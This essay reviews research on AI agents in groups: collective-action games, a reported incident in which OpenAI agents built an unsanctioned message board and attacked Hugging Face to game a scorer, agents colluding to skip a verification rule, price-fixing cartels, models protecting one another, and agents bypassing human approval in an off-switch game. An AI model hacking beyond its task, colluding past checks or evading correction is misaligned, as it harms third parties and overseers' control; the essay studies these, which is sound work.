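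The company in He and colleagues' study got around its bottleneck by giving much of the checking to AI. That may be sensible when engineers can undo a bad change in minutes. A health ministry that gives a vaccine to millions of people can't undo a mistake so easily, so it has good reason to keep people doing the checking, even if they are slow.

### When judgement is the bottleneck

AI would help more if agents could also decide what is worth doing and whether it has worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers on AI that were not yet public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission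 and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The engineering went better than expected. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of 11 collaborators polled beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers noted that the agents' initial ideas were much like those of the human authors.

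But the agents gave up on good ideas too easily. One planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on data they had invented or picked by hand. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved the work.

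A collective might do better, because some members could pursue an idea that others had dropped, but somebody would have to recognise the best result. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer was good at this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. If it can recognise good research, developers could use it to train better researchers.

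Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment, so a fault in the first agent's software is less likely to explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, and good results would weaken the claim that judgement is what is in short supply.

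### Why better answers don't stop free-riding

Even perfect judgement may not help with collective-action problems. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, the public goods game. Each member of a group has one unit of money and can keep or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the members, including those who gave nothing.

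Each member ends up with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a member of a group of four who contributes one unit gets back only half of it, losing 0.5 whatever the others do. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back about 0.03 and loses 0.97. A smarter adviser would only confirm that each member does better by not contributing, as with the ten countries deciding whether to cut their emissions.

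A discovery can help by raising the multiplier, which is the amount that each contribution produces. The multiplier has to be larger than the number of members for a contributor to get back more than it puts in. A technology would therefore have to make contributions more than twice as productive as they are now in the group of four, and more than 32 times as productive in the group of 64. This makes research more likely to end a dispute among a few neighbours than one among most of the world's governments, unless it produces something that each would buy for its own benefit, such as electricity that costs less than coal power.

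Information matters more when a problem needs only a certain number of contributors. In the second game that Willis and colleagues use, each member can keep or contribute one unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. A member gains on average by contributing only if the chance that their contribution will be the one that reaches the threshold is above 50 per cent. If all the others decide by tossing a coin, that chance is 37.5 per cent in a group of four and about 10 per cent in a group of 64. But a member who learned that the group was exactly one contribution short would have a selfish reason to make it. Better communication could therefore solve some of these problems without changing what anyone wants.

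### Agents that share a scarce resource

Willis and colleagues had three small models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, write strategies for these two games and for a third, in which players harvest a shared resource such as a forest. They asked for either a collective or a selfish attitude. Each model then turned its strategies into short programs, so that as many as 256 players could compete without running a model for every move.

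In the last stage, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude, played in groups, and tended to copy users who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is measured on a scale from 0 per cent, the lowest total a group could earn, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
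|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Small groups did better partly because some of them contained no selfish players. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of such users, and their success encourages others to copy them. A group of 64 is almost never made up only of such users. Users can produce a bad outcome in the simulation without wanting one, when they notice that someone else's assistant earns more and switch to the same settings.

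Strategies written to serve the group sometimes fell short too. In the resource game, 64 players who all used such strategies from Google's model achieved only about half of the possible welfare. A more capable model might correct that failure, because better strategies would have benefited every player.

The players couldn't talk, identify one another or punish anyone, so they had none of the monitoring and penalties in Ostrom's principles. The models were also small and used little reasoning. The experiment therefore shows what selfish imitation does without institutions, and is weaker evidence of what agents would do if they could make agreements.

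Being better at pursuing one's own gain doesn't solve the problem. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents running Google's Gemini Pro were instructed to maximise their own immediate gain in a game about dividing a resource. They settled at the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the public goods game, the equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

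Groups can also fail when nobody gains from the failure. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents shared a system that could serve two of them at a time. In each round, every agent either requested a unit or waited, without communicating with the others. More than two requests overloaded the system, and the agents that had made them lost a point. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller language models overloaded it in 54 per cent, and groups of larger ones in 73 per cent.

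Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike about the same recent history tend to make their requests together. They also warn that their comparison of model sizes is not fully controlled, because other settings differed between the runs. In groups of three with room for one, agents whose instructions described them as cautious overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, compared with 89 per cent for agents described as optimistic.

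Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on how scarce their shared resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Johnson compared simple agents with more sophisticated groups that combined different language models and learned from their results. When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, the sophisticated groups caused more overloads than the simple agents. When there was room for more than half, they caused fewer, and the rate fell almost to zero. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents.

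Group size mostly explains this result. As the agents learned, they tended to divide into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. A bloc of three acting together overloads a resource with room for two, but not one with room for four. In Johnson's example of seven electric cars, he would give them all the same simple software if there were two charging stations, and use varied models that learn if there were five.

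The paper's title overstates the findings, because "intelligence" here means variety and learning in a group of very small, old models, none of which reasoned about the problem. The simple agents also had a hidden advantage. They chose at random, with probabilities Johnson had set so that the expected number of requests matched the capacity. The sophisticated agents had to adapt without being told the capacity or the size of the group. Johnson cites the experiment with larger models as evidence that making models larger doesn't solve the problem, but that experiment has the weaknesses its authors describe.

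These queues are easier to fix than free-riding. If the four agents took turns in pairs, they would never overload the system. An agent that went out of turn would gain nothing, because its own request would cause an overload, so the agents need only a way to agree on a schedule. In the public goods game, by contrast, someone who has agreed to contribute can still gain by breaking the promise.

### Helping people agree

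AI could ease both kinds of problem by helping people reach agreements. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers all depend on how well groups of people perform. They compare collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's balancing pole, which helps with both gusts of wind and stumbles. They think people who study these risks focus too much on prisoner's dilemmas and too little on combining what different people know.

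Some of their examples are impressive. In one contest, a team took under nine hours to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States, by rewarding people for recruiting likely searchers as well as for finding balloons. A prediction market, in which people bet on future events, forecast rates of epidemic disease more accurately than extrapolation from past trends did. Ozone depletion became an international concern after a small group of atmospheric scientists discovered it and kept pressing the evidence on others.

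Yang and Sandberg also draw on Riedl and colleagues (2021), who found that a group's performance depends more on how its members interact than on their individual skill. If that is right, better procedures could improve an international panel even if its experts stayed the same. But Riedl's co-authors include Woolley, and independent teams have had trouble reproducing her group's earlier findings about collective intelligence. The research is also mostly about small groups with a shared task, which are very different from rival governments in negotiations.

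Yang and Sandberg go further and treat conflicting interests as a resource. In a school of fish, each member prefers a slightly different direction, and together they can follow a change in water temperature that no single fish can sense. The comparison works for differences in knowledge but is much less convincing for differences in interest. Fish in a school mostly want the same things, whereas a country that exports oil may lose from an agreement that helps nearly everyone else. The balloon contest is a better model for conflicting interests because the winning team changed what people stood to gain.

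A mediator can help when each side hides what it would accept. Suppose a country upstream on a river would release water during droughts for as little as $60 million a year, and the country downstream would pay up to $80 million. To get a better price, the first demands $90 million and the second offers $50 million, and the talks fail. If both gave their real limits to a mediator in confidence, it could propose $70 million without revealing either figure. An AI mediator could do this for thousands of disputes at once, and both sides could inspect its instructions.

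The parties can lie to the mediator too. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal when both sides keep their limits private and no outsider adds money. A more intelligent mediator can't escape this result. AI might still reduce the problem by providing independent estimates, such as what the water is worth to farmers, since a country can't exaggerate as freely when everyone can see the harvest figures.

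Easier bargaining would help when there are many parties. If each of 200 governments negotiated separately with every other, there would be 19,900 talks, which is one reason they negotiate in blocs and settle for crude common terms. AI agents could search for packages in which each country gives way on what matters less to it. A small island might support a trade rule it doesn't care about in return for money to build sea walls. Pooling information would help too. Yang and Sandberg report that agencies struggled to get usable data from governments during the COVID-19 pandemic and relied on websites that gathered it. But if every delegation took advice from copies of the same model, they might all overlook the same risk.

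Countries can be tempted to free-ride even on a good agreement. In the opening example, each of ten countries can pay 5 for a cut in emissions that brings every country a benefit of 1. A treaty could require cuts only if all ten sign. Each country would then gain a net 5 by signing and nothing by refusing, so all of them should sign.

A shrewd government might still refuse to sign. The other nine would gain 4 each by going ahead without it, so they might not carry out their threat to drop the treaty, and the government that refused would gain 9 without contributing. The nine could make signing the better choice by imposing a tariff that cost it more than 4. Agents could calculate the tariff and draft the treaty, but governments would have to impose the tariff, even if it also raised prices for their own voters.

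AI could do more to deter cheating after the treaty was signed. A country that secretly failed to cut would save 5 and lose 1 in benefits, a net gain of 4. If inspectors caught one cheat in five, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to deter it. If AI analysis of satellite images and fuel records helped them catch four in five, a penalty of just over 5 would be enough. Governments are more likely to agree to the smaller penalty.

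## Do AI instances coordinate without permission?

In the experiments with shared resources, agents often failed to cooperate even when all of them would have gained. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They assigned one another work, made rules for sharing it, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

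### A message board that nobody planned

The main independent account comes from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 7 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in.

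The agents ran in separate environments but downloaded software from the same internal service, and some noticed they could leave text there for others to read. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

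| Kind of message | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic status reports | 3,115 |

Many of the agents at OpenAI were stuck on the same kind of problem, so they had a reason to reply, unlike the agents on Moltbook, which left most questions unanswered.

Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, and still others were exchanging messages in late June. OpenAI replaced the download service on 6 July, which erased the June messages, but the next agents were communicating within a day of starting. OpenAI has also said that agents used unauthorised boards during training from May onwards. If using a board raised any agent's score, training could have made later agents more likely to look for one.

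About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the board became an organisation

About ten hours after the first request for help, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and unfinished projects, and the newcomer soon became the main coordinator. It noted that too many agents were duplicating work, divided the research into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

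Nobody had given it any authority, but it had the founder's notes, a large budget and a plan. Agents that received its requests may have taken them for instructions.

The agents also developed conventions for shared work. Each file or project could have an owner. Agents could use a HOLD to ask others to wait before changing something, or a VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only one agent would make changes. It looked at what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent that had restored it.

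The conventions didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Some ideas spread only after several attempts. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent was struggling with the number of entries in the main list. It had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its peers where to leave replies. Others copied this, and agents eventually sent over 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

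On 13 July, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. A signature lets readers check that a message comes from the sender it names. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board received 429 signed messages. At least one recipient seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

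This supports the optimists' claim that AI collectives can borrow institutions instead of spending centuries inventing them. Ownership, vetoes and signatures all appeared within five days, and all have human precedents that would have been in the agents' training data. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they had no such agent for comparison.

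### Risking a run for the group

Some projects required agents to risk their own tasks, for example by running an experiment that could crash their environment or by ending their run early so that others could learn from the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced an experiment and never reported back, and the others soon warned everyone not to repeat it. Another agent promised to take part but tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it could no longer pass its own task and that the result would save hundreds of others, and the agent apparently went ahead.

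The recruiter's argument can persuade an agent that cares very little about others. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing its own task, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 200 other agents by 1 percentage point each. On average, it would lose 0.05 passes and the others would gain 2 in total. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than a fortieth of its own.

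Many volunteers thought they had almost no chance left, so their sacrifices are weaker evidence of devotion to the group than they appear. Agents with more to lose were less consistent. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have kept it from passing. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but agreed after others urged it to.

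Agents did not seem to free-ride on the board, though players in public goods games often do. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and several passed on their notes as their runs ended. But posting a discovery takes an agent almost no effort, so a very slight inclination to help would be enough to explain most of this behavior.

### Joining the attack

The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. The agents believed ExploitGym's automatic scorer would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They wanted to know how the scorer worked, and some hoped to find clues in data held by Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one agent reported gaining access to part of the company's systems. After another agent confirmed this, hundreds left their projects to join in.

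Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the attack, and about 700 joined in total. By that afternoon, roughly 60 per cent of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Agents specialised in different parts of it, which they called lanes, and new coordinators assigned these lanes. The coordinator of the earlier projects played only a small part and lost interest when the attack produced nothing useful for its own plans.

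Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read the records. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not used such a scorer, and the agents had already worked out answers that would have passed. More than a thousand agents, most of them copies of one model, had organised themselves around this mistake, and the board's largest projects were attempts to get round a check that didn't exist.

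Many of the agents knew they were acting outside their task. In a sample of between 10 and 30 records, agents often wrote that their users did not intend the attack or other cheating, and Wijk and colleagues found none that concluded their users did intend it. One agent accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided changes that could have disrupted Hugging Face's service but kept using the access it had. A third considered emailing an outside researcher to ask for data and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as manipulation, and the third agent complied. The conventions that helped the agents attack a company could therefore also restrain them.

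But the agent asking about the email consulted the other agents instead of a person. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting people to the problem, and none that did. Some agents wrote that reporting it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one.

*Colosseum* (2026) presents a method for auditing groups of agents. The method requires evidence that agents acted on a hidden common aim, since agents may discuss collusion without carrying it out. The Hugging Face incident easily meets that standard, because hundreds of agents knowingly worked together against what their users wanted.

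### Why the agents worked together

The impossible tasks explain why many agents started looking for a way to cheat. Most of the agents that looked had a task they could not solve, and an agent that can solve its task has less reason to look. But an impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents and 30 per cent of them had impossible tasks, that was 6,000 agents, five times as many as used the board. Nobody knows how many of the other agents with impossible tasks found it.

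Removing impossible tasks from tests would help, as would giving agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done. But real work contains impossible tasks too. A customer may ask an agent to recover a file that no longer exists, and an agent that responds by searching for other people's systems would be dangerous.

The agents had a reason to cooperate because they expected to face the same scorer on their different tasks, so a general way to fool it would help them all. An AI system classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels in detail. The labels still suggest that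 most agents expected to benefit themselves, which makes this kind of cooperation much easier than cooperating to cut emissions or contribute to a public good.

Self-interest does not explain why agents obeyed strangers so readily. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with others in some situations, and OpenAI has since suggested that this training contributed. According to *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI also lists specification gaming, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals as causes. Wijk and colleagues did not test the effect of training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

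Training could still plausibly explain why agents accepted assignments so quickly and treated the board as an authority. OpenAI could test this by running versions of the model from before and after that training on the same impossible tasks, with the same kind of channel. If the earlier version found the board but ignored other agents' orders, the obedience probably came from OpenAI training its agents to cooperate, which they then did in a setting where OpenAI didn't want it.

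None of these causes requires the agents to have planned anything in advance. The incident fits Anderson's picture, in which instances become misaligned in similar circumstances, better than it fits a conspiracy among instances that were already scheming.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of this themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. The model made mistakes, which they sometimes took a while to notice. It had also taken part in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may have made the agents seem better intentioned or better organised than they were.

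Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model that did most of the work, so they couldn't repeat any part of the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. In a footnote, they say they took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

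How OpenAI selected the records may matter more than any of this. It searched for signs of the attack or use of the board, so the records contain almost nothing about agents that found no channel or ignored one. They show in detail how the organisation worked, but not how often agents in the same position would form one. Controlled experiments are better suited to measuring that.

### Learning to skip a check

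In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (September 2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. According to an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, over ten rounds each agent completed tasks such as testing code or extracting data, then exchanged messages with its partner and accepted or rejected the partner's work.

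Under the rule, an agent could accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how the partner had done it. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but the agents could send only 1,000 per round and could never deliver them, so the rule required them to reject all work. Yet both agents earned 10 points for every verdict that matched the truth, and their work was usually correct.

Honesty was therefore expensive. If p is the probability that the partner's work is correct, the expected rewards for one verdict are

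accepting: 10p

rejecting: 10(1−p)

In the follow-up by Luo and colleagues, p was about 0.87. Accepting without the log earned 8.7 points on average, and following the rule earned 1.3.

Across ten models, pairs of agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 94 per cent of runs. They did so in 66 per cent of all rounds, and it became a settled habit in 79 per cent of runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed with its partner to do this in 90 per cent of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 agents usually each dropped the rule without discussing it.

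The agents rarely colluded on impulse. Luo and colleagues report that no pair began colluding in the first round. Agents first rejected the work, learned that their verdict had been wrong, and wrote themselves a private note about it. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting work accepted it in the next round 64 per cent of the time after such a note, compared with 11 per cent after other notes.

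The agents' prompt clearly told them to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy", which puts the rule first. But the rule required them to reject nearly everything, which made their work look pointless. A human inspector might also start accepting summaries if their employer demanded a document that nobody could send. The result is therefore good evidence that agents will drop a rule that keeps reducing their reward, but weaker evidence that they are disposed to collude.

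Penalties for accepting bad work may not solve the problem, because better partners make the temptation stronger. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and that accepting faulty work costs a further λ points. Following the rule then pays better only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

With p at 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11. If partners are right 95 per cent of the time, it must exceed 36.

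Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a simplified version of the same game to find out what keeps collusion going. Fifteen pairs from each of three models played ten rounds without any reward, and none colluded. So the pairs needed the reward to start colluding, but not to continue. Pairs that had already colluded still accepted each other's unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of rounds, depending on the model, after Cahyono told them the rewards had stopped.

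After stopping the reward, Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a new agent. The remaining agent still accepted the new agent's unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, while the new agent never accepted unverified work. Telling one model's agents about the replacement made no difference. This suggests that the original partners had happened to form the same belief, that a summary was good enough evidence, and were not protecting each other. When Cahyono planted faulty work and let the agents send complete logs, agents that had colluded accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

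Cahyono's persistence figures may be too high for agents in general, because he studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds. He also used only one kind of task. But the results from the unrewarded pairs do not depend on that selection, and they show that these models had no general tendency to approve each other's work.

Reward alone doesn't explain the collusion. According to Rzeczpospolita, when Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents simply for accepting, Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of collusion fell from 72 per cent to zero. The newspaper infers that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as a way of reaching accurate verdicts. A reward for approving anything may also have looked more like a test to the agents.

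On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, collusion also varied widely between models, from 14 per cent of rounds for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate at its own tasks, colluded in 82 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B to base its verdicts on evidence, without changing the game's rewards. Its collusion rate fell from 65 to 1 per cent, with no detectable loss of accuracy on its own tasks. So an agent with an incentive to collude does not necessarily do so, at least in the game it trained on.

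### Agreeing on prices

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a simpler experiment in which three to eight agents sold the same product. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers tend to push the price down towards cost.

Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit of a product, and 100 customers buy one unit each in every round. If all four charge 15, each sells 25 units and makes a profit of 125. One seller could charge 14, win every customer and make 400 in that round. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, nobody makes a profit afterwards. Four rounds at 15 would have earned that seller 500, so a patient seller gains by keeping the price high.

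When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's profits, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

The agents still coordinated after losing all direct channels. They could see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. A seller can propose a higher price by raising its own, and its rivals can accept by raising theirs, without anyone sending a message. The main sign of collusion is a price that stays well above cost. Equal prices alone do not prove it, because sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price when they compete.

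*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes similar behaviour in a simulated auction. Models from every major developer used an optional chat to form cartels without being told to. Their prompt made maximum profit their only goal and instructed them to act purely as an algorithm for achieving it, which gave them little reason to consider the law or the customers.

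Two sellers that use the same model may need even less communication. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse a market in which both sellers let one pre-trained model set their prices, and they treat the model's built-in bias as one factor in the outcome. If the model tends to recommend high prices, both sellers will receive that advice, even if neither knows what the other is doing.

Price fixing is coordination at customers' expense, but it doesn't necessarily betray the people the agents work for. A shop owner may welcome the profits unless a competition authority intervenes. Price fixing is therefore weak evidence that agents would side with one another against their owners. In Anthropic's game, an agent loyal to its owner also had reason to cooperate with rivals.

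### Secret tools and loyalty to other models

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, gave agents a more explicit choice about whether to collude. They placed agents in a bluffing game and a game about managing a shared resource, and offered them tools for colluding in secret. Agents used a tool if it gave them an advantage, even when its description called it unfair and harmful to others. They were free to refuse, so this shows willingness. But the researchers had supplied the opportunity, and an agent in a game may reasonably assume that any tool on offer is part of the game.

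Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz have studied models that protect other models, which they might do even when they gain nothing themselves. If so, overseers can't rely on rewards alone to make AI systems report each other. This behaviour is hard to interpret, because a model that won't help delete another model may be loyal to it, may object to destroying anything valuable, or may be imitating loyal colleagues from stories in its training data. One way to tell these apart would be to ask the model to help delete an irreplaceable database and see whether it refuses just as readily.

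### How spontaneous the coordination was

In the experiments on checking and pricing, nobody told the agents to collude, but the designers rewarded collusion. Cahyono's unrewarded pairs are the clearest evidence of how much the reward mattered. The pricing game gives more reason for concern about channels, because the agents kept colluding after Anthropic removed the obvious one. The agents at OpenAI went further by finding the channel, building the organisation and choosing the target themselves, although an impossible task and perhaps their training had pushed them in that direction.

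The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the alarmed view, that agents will coordinate without permission when they share an obstacle or a reward and can observe one another. The evidence doesn't show that AI systems generally prefer each other to humans, and none of these studies measures how often such coordination occurs in ordinary use.

These conditions are common. A company may set a target for how much code each team finishes, tell its AI reviewers to examine every change in full, and give them too little time or context to do so. The reviewers could then help everyone meet the target by learning to approve code without reading it, while any that kept rejecting good code would seem to be the problem.

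## Do well-behaved instances make a well-behaved group?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had formed a group that nobody approved, but companies will set up most groups of agents on purpose, using a model whose instances have each passed safety tests. Those tests are enough only if safety composes, meaning that a group is safe whenever each of its members is. Many properties don't compose. For example, a bridge that can hold 40 tonnes can carry a 15-tonne lorry, but it may collapse if three of them cross together.

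### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A user could ask one agent which houses in a town have sold for the most money, a second which residents have posted about going abroad this week, and a third to match names to addresses. An estate agent, a travel company or a courier might make any one of these requests, but a burglar could combine the answers to find expensive houses that are empty.

Each agent could refuse every request it recognised as harmful and still help the burglar. The hackers who split a spying campaign among Claude agents exploited this. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors fail against such attacks when they examine each agent's record separately. Filters that block a whole subject, such as the most dangerous areas of biology, can stop the harmless-looking parts too, but only within that subject. A monitor could also read all the requests together,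 though not if the user sends them to three different companies.

In these cases a person supplies the bad aim. A group can also go wrong when its owner and all its members mean well.

### Agents that stop waiting for approval

Developers want agents to be corrigible, that is, to let people correct them or switch them off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are corrigible alone can stop being corrigible in a group.

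They build on the off-switch game, a 2017 model of a single agent. The agent can act at once, wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which is negative if it does harm, and switching off has a value of 0. The person knows u but the agent doesn't. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative.

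If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as acting. An action that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6 is worth 2 on average if the agent acts without waiting. If the agent waits, it is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the gain and prevents the loss.

But people do make mistakes. In the model, the person approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

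where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 only about 73 per cent of the time, so a confident agent has a reason not to ask. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

The agent therefore waits if it is uncertain enough about the action and trusts the person's judgement enough. When σ and β are both 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

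In the two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. The first campaign earns u₁ if it runs alone, and the second earns u₂. If both run, they share the budget and together earn 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1 in each case. Each agent is corrigible on its own because 0.48 is below 0.5.

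Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for all members to wait, and there is no equilibrium in which a member would rather do something other than wait. The table gives agent 1's expected profit, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 if it launched alone. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Agent 1 then expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, so it doesn't go back to waiting. Neither agent would gain by switching itself off. Both therefore launch without asking the manager, although each expected a better result if both waited.

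The cause is the risk that the manager will make a mistake. If agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let f be the joint profit. When agent 2 acts and agent 1 waits, the manager chooses between f and u₂. Subtracting u₂ from both options turns this into a choice between 0 and

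z = f − u₂

which is the difference that agent 1's action makes. This is the single-agent game again, with z in place of u, so agent 1 waits only if z passes the test that u had to pass. In the example, z is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. By agent 1's beliefs it has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is then 0.16, and agent 1 doesn't wait.

If the two profits add up, z equals u₁, and the group is corrigible exactly when each member is. This holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from addition can break it. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to contribute 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call the additive case "knife-edge". But an agent that expected only 0.1 would now expect to contribute 0.25 and would still wait, so a small departure affects only agents already close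 to the limit.

The proof assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and don't change their own. They must also doubt the manager, because waiting would never be the worse choice if the manager never made mistakes. They defer only because they calculate that deferring is the better choice. A model trained to stop when told, whatever it expected to lose, would not behave this way. The theorem therefore removes one theoretical reason for expecting groups of AI agents to accept correction, but it doesn't predict what language models will do.

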